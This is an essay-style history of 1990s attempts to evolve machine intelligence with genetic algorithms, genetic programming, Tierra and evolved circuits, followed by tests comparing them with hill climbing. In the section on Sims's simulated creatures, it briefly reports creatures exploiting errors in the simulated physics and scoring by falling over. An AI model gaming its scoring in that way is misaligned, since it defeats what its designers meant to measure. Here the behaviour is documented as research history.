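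Biologists knew much less about what mattered in evolution. Hillis noted that they could explain why flying animals have light bones but not why some animals evolved flight and others did not. Except in the simplest cases, they could not explain how fast evolution went or in which direction. Anyone hoping to evolve intelligence would therefore have to guess which features of the natural process to keep. Hillis admitted that if his simulation had failed to produce working sorting programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. A run might fail because the population was too small, the encoding was bad, or the whole approach was wrong.

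Hillis also expected less from evolution than later accounts of his work suggest. He told a story in which ancestral apes imitated one another's calls. The catchier "songs" spread, and some became useful because they fitted particular situations, such as finding food. Apes that understood the songs did better, so the apes and the songs evolved together. In this account, human intelligence consists of a brain that can hold ideas and the ideas themselves, which pass from one person to another. Hillis guessed that an artificial emergent system would supply only the brain, and people would then have to fill it with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. This brought him close to Turing's child machine. In 1995 he still thought a thinking machine would have to take part in human culture to become smart.

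Hillis called the project a dream and said he was "propelled more by hope than by the probability of success". He was bolder in 1995, although he had achieved little since then beyond further success at sorting.

### Why the idea appealed

The argument spread partly because of disappointment with expert systems, which companies had bought with enthusiasm in the early 1980s. Programmers had to interview specialists to get the rules, and then keep thousands of rules consistent. The systems coped badly with cases nobody had foreseen, and by the end of the decade many buyers had lost interest. Hillis's imaginary team, with its vision box and grammar box, caricatured this way of working, and readers who had seen expert systems struggle had some reason to want a different approach.

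The new parallel computers suited evolution unusually well. A genetic algorithm scores each candidate separately, so a machine with thousands of processors can give each candidate its own processor. These computers also made the hardware seem nearly sufficient for intelligence. In his 1988 essay, Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need to store about a billion bits of acquired knowledge, give or take a factor of a hundred. He based this partly on memory experiments in which people seem to learn fewer than 100 bits a second. Someone who learned at that top speed for sixteen hours a day and forgot nothing would know less than 50 billion bits at the age of twenty. Hillis guessed that human-like thought would require reading memory at about 10¹¹ bits a second, which a Connection Machine with 65,536 processors could already do. If he was right, the program was what was missing,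 and evolution might produce it.

Few experts were so sure about the hardware. In August 1992 Hillis's company held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

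Genetic algorithms were also easy to try. In *Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of the field, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) say the algorithms became popular partly because they require less of a problem than most other search techniques. Since the method needs only a score for each candidate, a person with no theory of intelligence could hope to evolve a mind if they had some way to score intelligence.

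Practical experience was less encouraging. Bäck and colleagues warn against treating evolutionary algorithms as ready-made tools. In many applications, the best solutions had come only after people substantially changed the standard algorithms, and many researchers combined them with conventional search or specialist knowledge. Evolving a mind would probably require more adaptation than a problem such as factory scheduling.

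The Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in 1984 to study complex systems, made the idea of evolving a mind look like part of a wider inquiry. Physicists, biologists, economists and computer scientists there were all asking how simple parts produce complicated wholes, and Langton, Holland and Mitchell all worked there at various times. Hillis tied the same interests together in a history of the universe in which particles organised themselves into chemistry, chemistry into life, cells into animals and animals into societies, with thinking machines as the next step. Each of those transitions happened in its own way, and knowing that cells once formed animals does not help anyone write a fitness function for reasoning. The story is still attractive, and it makes machine intelligence seem almost due.

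### How large the boom was

Jarmo Alander, a Finnish computer scientist, tried to list everything published on genetic algorithms. The result, *An Indexed Bibliography of Genetic Algorithms* (Alander, 1994), has more than 3,000 references for the years 1957 to 1993. In 1997 Bäck and colleagues described the growth in the field's publications and conferences as steady and "still exponential". They attributed the field's long earlier obscurity mainly to a lack of powerful computers, and partly to faults in the early methods.

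Their survey opened the first issue of a new journal, *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, in April 1997. It cites the proceedings of 23 conferences and workshops held since 1985:

| Subject of the meetings | Proceedings cited |
|---|---:|
| Genetic algorithms | 6 |
| Evolutionary programming | 5 |
| Problem-solving methods taken from nature | 4 |
| Evolutionary computation in general | 4 |
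| Theory of genetic algorithms | 3 |
| Genetic programming | 1 |

Very little of this activity was about building a mind. Bäck and colleagues say that optimisation was by far the largest use of genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and evolutionary programming, so they discuss all three mainly as ways of optimising. Evolutionary programming had begun as an attempt at AI, but by 1997 even its users were mostly tuning lists of numbers. Despite his hopes, David Fogel introduced the survey by Bäck and colleagues and his own as milestones in the acceptance of evolutionary algorithms as practical tools for engineers.

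Genetic programming was the branch closest to the hope of evolving intelligent software, because it evolves programs. *An Indexed Bibliography of Genetic Programming* (Alander, 1995) lists 220 references. Alander had already collected 3,000 or more on genetic algorithms, so genetic programming made up at most about 7% of the literature. The share devoted to general AI must have been much smaller, since a paper on evolving a program to fit a curve need not mention minds.

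### Publicity

Magazines gave a different impression. Utne Reader's *W. Daniel Hillis* (1995) described Hillis as trying to evolve a thinking machine and called this "a Faustian vision". Hillis had written that evolution "may" produce one. An introduction to the online version of his chapter *Close To The Singularity* (1996) changed this to "may well". It added that his work demonstrated that an evolved system becomes greater than the sum of its parts, though programs that sort numbers are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

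An article in *Discover* magazine from around 2000, *Machines that Think*, shows how far the headline could be from the work. Lemley argues that robots are clumsy and second-rate compared with living things because people designed them, and that anyone who wants excellence should use natural selection. The article's examples are that a cat is nimbler than any off-road vehicle and a human hand more dexterous than any robotic claw. Moravec's example, flight, points the other way, because designed machines overtook flying animals within decades.

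Lemley's longest example is a whisky company in Scotland, where five employees used to plan which of its 7 million casks to move each week. A genetic algorithm took over most of the planning, usually settling on a plan after about 200 generations. One person could then run the system, and warehouse efficiency nearly doubled. The program was valuable and ingenious, but it could only plan cask movements.

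The specialists Lemley interviewed differed in tone. David Goldberg, who wrote the 1989 textbook, said that computers were now solving problems creatively and that companies would fall behind if they ignored the method. Melanie Mitchell called it a technology, not a panacea, and thought other algorithms would remain better for other problems. She believed evolutionary computation was narrowing the gap between machines and living things, but she thought a truly intelligent computer was not near. It would need a humanlike body and some human desires, she thought, which breeding programs on a fixed task would not provide.

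### The name, and the people who used it

The physicist Cosma Shalizi blamed the name for the loose talk about genetic algorithms. In *Evolutionary computation* (1998), a page of notes on the subject, he wrote that if Holland had picked a dull name such as "stochastic combinatory optimization", "nobody would babble about it at all". He objected to writers who kept describing the method as teaching computers to have sex. But he thought the method itself was neat and significant, and called Holland's 1975 book one of the best scientific books he had ever read.

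He was probably right about much of the publicity. Words such as "gene", "offspring" and "fitness" make it easy to forget that the program is copying strings and comparing scores. But the name doesn't explain all of the idea's appeal. Turing compared the search for a child machine to evolution years before Holland devised the genetic algorithm, and Moravec's argument does not depend on any algorithm. Both relied on the fact that intelligence evolved, which is striking whatever the algorithm is called.

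Artificial life researchers took the biological language most seriously. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among them in the early 1990s, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute, and described it in *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, many of them believed that the self-replicating programs they wrote were real forms of life and not just models of it. This belief is separate from the hope of evolving a mind, since bacteria are alive but do not think. But someone who accepts a short self-copying program as an organism may find it easier to believe that its descendants could be intelligent.

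Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife* summarises Helmreich's argument that the researchers' ideas about kinship, gender, race, economics and the origin of the universe shaped the simulated worlds they made. One chapter covers the spiritual side of the field. Ray, for instance, had spoken of playing god in Tierra, where he could see everything that happened and change the laws at will.

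Some readers interested in the field found this unfair. One, in a review also titled *Silicon Second Nature* (2001), took Helmreich to be saying that the researchers' biases as white, Western, middle-class men had polluted everything they did, and disagreed so often that the reviewer began carrying a pad to write down objections. A simulation can work well whatever its author believes about families or markets. But whoever builds a simulated world must decide what counts as an individual, how it reproduces and what it competes for, and experimenters in the 1990s had no theory of intelligence for judging which decisions were right.

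## The experiments that raised hopes, 1990 to 1999

The hopes of the 1990s rested on a few striking demonstrations in which programs, circuits or simulated animals evolved to do things their designers had not planned in detail. To judge the promise of these demonstrations, it helps to distinguish between what evolution produced and what the designers supplied.

### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network for three numbers can compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Starting from 3, 2, 1, these steps give 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. For 16 numbers, the shortest possible list is very hard to find, and experts had more than once wrongly believed they had found it.

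In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve a sorting network using a population of 65,536. Each individual carried two versions of a list of 60 comparisons, like the paired chromosomes of an animal. Where the versions agreed, the network got one comparison, and where they differed it got both, so a network could have from 60 to 120 comparisons. Its fitness was the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred.

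Most of the best known networks began with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave the search a head start by putting those into every individual and randomising only the rest. He also set the minimum length at 60 comparisons because the best human design had 60.

| 16-input network | Comparisons |
|---|---:|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
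| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolved against ordinary tests | 65 |
| Hillis, evolved against evolving tests | 61 |

The first runs got stuck at 65. One good solution, or a few equally good ones, would spread across the population, and progress would usually stop. Most of the tests had also become so easy that nearly every network passed them, so they did little to show which networks were better.

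Hillis solved both problems with coevolution, in which the fitness of one population depends on another evolving population. The second population consisted of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. Each parasite was paired with the network at the same place on a grid and scored a point for every test that network failed. If many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. The population of networks therefore kept changing, even after tens of thousands of generations. Because the tests were hard, each network needed only a few per generation.

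The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. If the 32 starting comparisons stayed in place, the other 29 evolved. Hillis wrote that the parasites made the runs consistently better and faster, but he gave only the best result for each method, so it is hard to tell how large the usual improvement was.

In this paper he presented the method as a way of solving optimisation problems and made no claim about minds. He found it ironic that each attempt to improve the method's optimisation brought it closer to real biology. That was encouraging for anyone who hoped to evolve intelligence, because it suggested that copying more of nature would bring further gains.

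### Ray's Tierra

Thomas Ray wanted evolution without a fitness function. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he argued that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as success. His simulated world, Tierra, was a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions. Programs competed in it for space and processor time, and those that failed to copy themselves died out.

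Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. Its 80 instructions found the program's beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the same length and copied the program into it. When memory was 80% full, a part of the system called the reaper began to delete programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. The system also mutated programs by changing bits at random.

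Programs could not write over their neighbours, but they could read and run their neighbours' code, which made parasites possible. A change to one bit could turn the marker in front of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. Those offspring could still reproduce by running the copying routine of a complete program nearby. Ray had not planned for parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

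Other programs then evolved that exploited or resisted one another in new ways:

| Type of program | Length of an example | How it reproduced |
|---|---:|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Used its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Immune host | 79 | Copied itself and drove out the 45-instruction parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Got around that immunity |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over a parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite |
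| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduced only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between cooperating programs and took over their processors |

Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray switched off mutation and ran programs of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he added a parasite, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions.

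Evolution also shortened the programs. When each program gets roughly equal processor time, a short one finishes copying sooner and leaves more offspring. According to *Evolving Parallel Computation*, a later paper on Tierra, programs that reproduced without help eventually shrank to as few as 22 instructions. *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine, *Messenger*, says that such a program reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. This was impressive optimisation, but it was the opposite of the growth in complexity that Ray wanted.

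Ray modeled his work on the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, when many kinds of animals appeared in the fossil record. He reasoned that since machine code can express any computation, evolving code "should be able to generate any level of complexity". But the fact that complex programs are possible is no reason to expect selection to reach them.

Ray tried giving longer programs proportionally more processor time, so that length neither helped nor handicapped them. Programs with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs with lengths of about 400 to 800 took over, and no run went on to reach substantially greater lengths. When Ray favoured long programs outright, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. However, length is a poor measure of complexity, because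 a long program may contain much useless code. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) measured complexity separately in a length-neutral run and found that the programs grew longer but not more complex.

Ray wrote in *Network Tierra* (1997) that the original system had shown "only modest increases in complexity". He attributed this to its environment, which offered little except memory and other programs. A 1994 article from the California Academy of Sciences described him as wanting the digital equivalents of hummingbirds, pumas and hominids. He estimated that a single computer with a rich enough environment would cost $300 million, so he planned to spread Tierra over a network of donated machines.

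He also wanted programs that resembled multicellular animals. A program can run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time, and they share its code much as cells share one genome. In the experiments reported in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994), selection increased the number of threads, which let programs copy themselves faster, but all the threads did the same kind of work. The network version was meant to produce threads with different jobs, like the tissues of a body.

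Ray gave that version a much more elaborate ancestor. According to *The Network Ancestor*, he designed it in April 1996 and refined it over the following year. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes its mature form as having ten cells, two for reproduction and eight for sensing the network. Ray therefore designed the first division into tissues himself, and evolution had only to preserve or extend it.

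Tierra remains the best evidence from the decade that simple copying and mutation can produce relationships nobody designed. But its parasites and cheaters appeared early, and what followed did not resemble the Cambrian explosion. Artificial life researchers still considered open-ended evolution an unsolved problem. The term means evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed target. Standish says this problem was by far the biggest issue at their conference in 2000, where about six of the 14 agreed open problems concerned it directly or indirectly. Critics later proposed several explanations for why complexity stalled.

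### Koza's evolved programs

John Koza of Stanford University was the main champion of genetic programming, which evolves programs written as trees. The tree for the formula x × x + 1 looks like this:

```
      +
     / \
    ×   1
   / \
  x   x
```

The computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up, multiplying x by itself and then adding 1. Suppose the experimenter wants a formula that gives 0, 2, 6 and 12 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. This tree gives 1, 2, 5 and 10, so its errors add up to 4. Another tree in the population, (x − 2) × 3, has a total error of 26.

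If crossover swaps the 1 in the first tree with the x in the second, the first becomes x × x + x, which is exactly right. The second becomes (1 − 2) × 3, which is always −3 and has a total error of 32. Both offspring are valid formulas because every branch produces a number. The experimenter supplies the ingredients (here x, some constants, and the operations +, − and ×) and the examples that determine the score.

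In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) summarizes his 1992 book as arguing that virtually any problem in AI or machine learning can be restated as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming is a successful way to carry out that search. If both claims held without exception, genetic programming would be a route to general AI. The first is plausible, since a general AI would still be a program. The second depends on whether the search works for hard problems, which the early examples could not settle. Koza later described the problems he worked on from 1987 to 1994 as toy problems, and other researchers questioned whether some of his benchmarks needed evolution at all.

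His electrical circuits were a more serious test. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues evolved six kinds of circuit, including filters, an amplifier and a robot controller. Each program tree was a set of instructions for building a circuit from an "embryo", a few fixed parts joined by wires that the program could alter. The tree's functions inserted components or rearranged the connections, and other branches set the components' values.

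One task was to design a lowpass filter, a circuit that had to pass all frequencies below 1,000 Hz and suppress all those above 2,000 Hz. A standard program called SPICE simulated each circuit at 101 frequencies. The fitness function added up the differences between the actual and ideal voltages, multiplying unacceptable ones by ten. The population had 640,000 members, spread over 64 processors.

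In one run, a circuit in generation 32 met the requirement at every frequency, after the computer had tested about 21 million candidates. The circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, a layout George Campbell had patented in 1917. Other runs produced other known designs, including one Wilhelm Cauer had patented in the 1930s. To get a highpass filter, the experimenters changed only the fitness function, and evolution found the corresponding ladder with the two types of component swapped.

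The robot controller was perhaps the most surprising result. It had to steer a robot to any point in a small area as quickly as possible, and the robot could not turn on the spot. The fastest route to some nearby points begins by moving away from them, and the evolved circuit did this although the fitness function had no term for it. Its total time over 72 targets was 1.541 hours, against a known optimum of 1.518 hours.

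Koza and colleagues stressed that they had given the search no significant knowledge of electrical engineering, such as the laws engineers use to analyse filters. The program did change circuits without such knowledge. But the simulator applied those laws to every candidate, and the experimenters chose the starting circuit (the "embryo"), the components and the scoring. The method replaced the engineer's reasoning about what to try next, though someone still had to define a good circuit precisely enough for a computer to score the candidates.

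By 1996 Koza and colleagues had begun to claim, in *Four problems for which a computer program evolved by genetic programming*, that evolved programs were competitive with human performance. In a later article, Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention, being publishable as a new scientific result, or holding its own in a contest with human-written programs. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results, about a third of them from the 1990s. They included a network that sorts seven items in 16 steps and a program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written teams at a robot football tournament.

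Outsiders can check whether a result meets these criteria, but the criteria set very different standards. Using 64 processors and a modern simulator to match a 1917 patent is a smaller achievement than inventing the filter in 1917, when nobody could test millions of circuits. The criteria also do not require a program to do more than one thing.

Koza and colleagues nevertheless connected the circuits to AI. They cited the machine learning pioneer Arthur Samuel, who defined the field's aim as getting machines to show behaviour that people would assume involved intelligence if a human did it. Designing an amplifier fits this definition, but so does doing long division. A machine can therefore meet it with a narrow skill and come no closer to general intelligence.

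### Sims's creatures

The most popular demonstration came from Karl Sims, who worked at Hillis's company, Thinking Machines. In 1994 he evolved simulated animals made of rectangular blocks, with body and controller evolving together. The genotype was a network of nodes, each describing a block, its joint and the control circuits inside it. A node could be used several times, so one description of a leg could produce four legs with four copies of the same controller.

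Sims scored the creatures on how fast they swam or moved over land, how high they jumped, or how well they followed a light. A typical population had 300 members, of which one fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

Some creatures paddled with flippers, and others swam like snakes. On land they hopped, crawled, or rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. Sims presented these results mainly through pictures and descriptions, and did not compare the creatures' speeds with those of hand-designed ones. Much of their appeal came from seeing them move like animals although nobody had animated them.

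Sims had supplied the physics, the sensors, the joints and 23 kinds of control element, including two that produced regular waves, which are useful for paddling. He also had to block shortcuts. A tall creature could score well for movement by falling over, so he let each one fall and settle before timing it. Some creatures also evolved to benefit from errors in the simulated physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's web page about the project, includes outtakes of unexpected cheats.

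*Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims 1994) describes a second project, in which creatures competed for control of a cube and their fitness depended on the results. As in Hillis's work, the standard for success could rise as the opponents improved.

Sims hoped for more than animation. Like Hillis and de Garis, he thought evolution might be a practical way to create intelligent behaviour too complicated for people to understand. Some of his creatures' controllers were already hard to analyse, which made this easy to imagine. But a controller that is hard to analyse may still produce only simple behaviour, such as beating four flippers in time.

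### Robots and a chip at Sussex

In 1994 Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff at the University of Sussex in England applied evolution to a real machine, a camera that hung from a frame and moved around a small arena. They evolved controllers to guide the camera to a white triangle and not to a white rectangle. The genotype specified a neural network and which small patches of the camera's image the network would receive. One successful controller needed only two patches, placed so that a slanted edge affected them differently from a vertical one. This solution was simple but probably useless for recognising anything else.

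Harvey had also developed an alternative to the usual view that crossover combines building blocks. He expected long-term evolution to resemble the history of a species, whose members are all already similar and change gradually through mutation.

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, drew on this theory when he evolved a circuit on a real chip in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a chip whose cells software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and had no clock or external parts to measure time, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

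Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the cells. For each of the 50 individuals, the computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of one tone or the other, and measured the output. Fitness depended on the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Testing one circuit took five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

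No circuit in the first generation showed any ability to do the task, and the best one produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. The behaviour looked perfect on the screen at generation 3,500, and the last occasional errors disappeared at about generation 4,100. As Harvey's theory predicted, the population had become genetically similar before its fitness began to rise.

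Thompson then held the output of one cell after another constant to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant still badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would normally avoid such effects, but the fitness function measured only the final voltage, so selection favoured whatever worked on that particular chip.

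But the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly only over a range of about 10°C. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, so a circuit that was slightly better than its rivals received no credit. He had to measure the average voltage instead, and adjust the formula so that circuits which just passed the input through would score zero. He concluded that finding a good way to score behaviour can be difficult. He managed it for a tone detector with some electronics and a few trials, but nobody knew how to give similar partial credit for the first steps towards general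 intelligence.

### Where improvement stopped

A fixed task selects only for the abilities it rewards. Thompson continued his experiment for about a thousand generations after the circuit became perfect, and the best circuit's behaviour did not visibly change. The other fixed tasks had similar limits. Scores did not rise if a filter that passed the right frequencies also amplified speech, or if a swimming creature remembered where it had been.

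Success at one task usually did not help with the next. Koza and colleagues could reuse their software for a highpass filter, but the search started again from random circuits. Sims did better in one case. He put a simulated swimming snake on land, and its descendants evolved to crawl. But a person had to choose the new environment and write a new fitness function for it.

Coevolution removed the fixed standard but did not widen the task. Hillis's parasites could produce harder lists of numbers, but the task was still to sort them. Tierra had no assigned task and was the fairest test of whether evolution would continue by itself. Its programs evolved many ways to exploit one another, then stopped becoming more complex.

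The strongest evidence of continuing progress was that Koza's results improved as computers did. The machine his group started with in 1987 produced no human-competitive results. The fastest one it used, from 2000 to 2002, was about 13,900 times as powerful and produced 12. Koza expected still faster computers to produce more results, and more intricate ones. But this progress came from separate runs on problems that people had chosen and scored. No population in these experiments kept adding new abilities until it became more generally capable.

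## Tests against simpler search, 1991 to 1997

The demonstrations of the 1990s showed that evolution could find good designs, but few showed that a simpler method would have failed. In 1991 Lawrence Davis reported that a simple bit-flipping hill climber beat genetic algorithms on several of the functions researchers used to test them. Others then began making such comparisons deliberately.

The tests usually counted fitness evaluations, the number of candidates a program has to score before it succeeds. In most serious applications, scoring takes far longer than everything else the program does. Thompson's computer, for example, spent five seconds testing each circuit.

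### The Royal Road

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Mitchell, Forrest and Holland set out to test the building-block hypothesis, the claim that crossover finds good solutions by joining short patterns that raise fitness. They wrote that users of genetic algorithms generally took it as "an article of faith". Many also believed, without a firm basis in theory, that crossover would let the algorithm beat hill climbing on a wide range of hard problems.

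The three researchers designed a problem to suit crossover. Each candidate was a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones earned 8 points, and an incomplete block earned nothing. Completing a designated pair of neighbouring blocks earned a bonus of 16, completing half the string earned 32, and completing all of it earned 64. These steps were supposed to lay out a "royal road" to the string of all ones.

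In the first tests, over 50 runs with a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found it in 256,000 evaluations. The experimenters had expected the bonuses for pairs and halves to act as stepping stones, but the genetic algorithm needed only 427 generations without them.

Forrest and Mitchell then tried other kinds of hill climbing. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, repeated the comparison on the simplest Royal Road problem, R1, which has the eight blocks and no bonuses. They used three climbers:

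- Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries all 64 single-bit flips and makes the one that raises the score most.
- Next-ascent hill climbing goes through the bits in order and keeps each improvement as it finds it.
- Random-mutation hill climbing flips one bit at random and keeps the change if the score does not fall.

The first two start again from a new random string when no flip raises the score. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, gives the number of evaluations each method needed to find the best string, over 200 runs:

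| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 | 54,208 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | more than 256,000 | more than 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | more than 256,000 | more than 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 | 5,775 |

The researchers had expected the genetic algorithm to win, but random-mutation hill climbing beat it by a factor of ten. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the large gap between the three hill climbers to a small difference in their rules. Only the random-mutation climber accepts a change that leaves the score the same.

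This matters because R1 is mostly flat, like the mesas Minsky described. A block with seven ones scores no higher than a block with none. In about 78% of random strings, no single flip completes a block, so a climber that accepts only improvements is stuck where it starts. The random-mutation climber also accepts flips that leave the score unchanged, so it can keep moving until it completes a block. It then keeps that block, because it rejects any flip that lowers the score.

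Counting evaluations leaves out one advantage of a population. With 128 processors, the genetic algorithm could score a whole generation at once and finish in about 480 rounds, while a single hill climber would need about 6,200. But a programmer with 128 processors could also run many hill climbers in parallel, so this comparison overstates the genetic algorithm's advantage.

### Hitchhiking

Mitchell and colleagues attributed the genetic algorithm's slowness mainly to hitchhiking, a term from population genetics. When a string completes a block, its higher score gives it more offspring. Those offspring inherit the block along with the rest of the string, including any zeros where the best string has ones, so these zeros spread even though they add nothing to the score.

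Mitchell describes a typical run in which the second, fourth and eighth blocks were each complete in two members of the initial population, and the other five blocks were complete in none. Strings with the second or fourth block multiplied quickly, but they had several zeros in the third block, between them. Crossover seldom separates neighbouring positions, so the zeros spread along with the good blocks. A complete third block appeared early on, and strings carrying it increased a little before strings with the hitchhiking zeros displaced them. The same thing happened when the block reappeared.

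Hitchhiking also explains why the bonuses in the first study slowed the search. With the bonuses, a string that completed a pair scored 32, against 8 for a string with a single block. Descendants of the higher-scoring string took over the population within a few generations, and blocks already found at other positions were often lost, so the search had to find them again.

In *The Royal Road Not Taken*, Howard and Sheppard later estimated how much of the genetic algorithm's delay hitchhiking caused. In their mathematical model of the algorithm, every incomplete block received fresh random bits each generation, so no unwanted zeros could spread. The model needed about 18,432 evaluations on average, while a real genetic algorithm with the same settings needed about 64,490. Hitchhiking therefore accounted for most of the delay. But even without it, the genetic algorithm took three times as long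 as the hill climber. Howard and Sheppard attributed the remaining delay to the extra work of maintaining a population and to chance losses when that population was small.

### The idealised genetic algorithm

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast a genetic algorithm could be if it worked exactly as the theory supposed. Their idealised version generates a random string at each step. When a string contains a new block, the program saves the block and immediately joins it to the ones it already has.

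Any particular block has a 1 in 256 chance of being complete in a random string. With all eight still to find, the program needs about 256 ÷ 8 = 32 strings to find one. With seven left, it needs about 256 ÷ 7 = 37, and the last block takes 256. For N blocks of eight bits, the expected total is approximately:

256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For eight blocks this gives 696, which was also the average over 200 simulated runs.

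The hill climber does worse because it changes only one bit at a time. If the string were a single block, it would need 301.2 evaluations on average to complete it. With eight blocks, it takes about that long to complete the first one. It then wastes one flip in eight on the finished block, so the second takes about 301.2 × 8/7 = 344. When only one block is left, seven flips in eight are useless, and the last block takes about 2,410. The expected total is:

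301.2 × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For eight blocks this is 6,549, reasonably close to the 6,179 the experimenters observed. The two formulas differ mainly by a factor of N, the number of blocks. The idealised algorithm should therefore be about eight or nine times as fast as the hill climber on R1, and its advantage should be greater on longer strings.

But the idealised algorithm has an unfair advantage because it can recognise each correct block, whereas a real genetic algorithm receives only one score for the whole string. Anyone who knew the blocks in advance could write down the answer without searching.

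A real genetic algorithm can only approximate the ideal, and its requirements conflict. It needs a large population, slow selection and plenty of mutation so that each part of the string keeps receiving new combinations. It also needs selection strong enough to preserve the blocks it has found, and crossover frequent enough to join them soon after they appear. More mutation adds variety but breaks up more finished blocks. At the mutation rate used on R1, 0.005 per bit, about 4% of copies of a complete block contain an error.

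Mitchell and colleagues then designed a problem, R4, that balanced these demands better. It had 128 bits and 16 blocks, and a string's fitness rose by only 0.2 for each new level it reached: one block, a pair, a group of four, and a group of eight. Because the rewards were small, a successful string could not take over the population so quickly. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber found a first block in similar times, but the genetic algorithm reached pairs and groups of four much faster. In 37 runs, it reached a group of four about twice as often. Neither method reached a group of eight within a million evaluations.

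The genetic algorithm won this test, but on a problem that the researchers had redesigned after it lost. In *Potholes on the Royal Road*, Belding (2001) instead made the Royal Road problem harder for hill climbers by adding "potholes", small dips in fitness between a single block and a pair. Random-mutation hill climbing could not cross them because every route required a bit flip that lowered the score, and the genetic algorithm won. Belding then wrote a hill climber that accepted drops as deep as the potholes, and it beat the genetic algorithm.

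That climber depended on knowing how deep the potholes were. Belding thought that someone with enough knowledge of a narrow class of problems could probably always design a method that would beat the genetic algorithm on them. The practical question was how much knowledge a method could include before it became too specialised or too expensive to design.

The comparison on R1 measured only how long each method took to find a perfect string. Mitchell points out that many users want a good enough answer quickly, and that Holland was more interested in how a system performs while it is still adapting. Genetic algorithms seemed good at finding promising regions, and hill climbers at reaching the best point within a region, so a combination often did better than a genetic algorithm alone. This is a reasonable defence of the method as an engineering tool, but it gives little support to the hope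 that crossover would assemble something as complicated as a mind, since it had trouble assembling eight blocks that experimenters had designed for it.

### Lang, Koza and the value of fit parents

Genetic programming faced a similar challenge. *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem* (Lang, 1995) returned to a task from Koza's 1992 book, designing a circuit that computes a given logical function. Koza had shown that genetic programming was more efficient than generating programs at random, but Lang showed that hill climbing was more efficient still.

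Lang's climber kept only the best program found so far and crossed it with random ones. If crossover works by combining good parts from good parents, random partners should be much worse than members of a fit population. Lang suggested that, on this task, pieces of fit programs might have no special value when moved into other programs.

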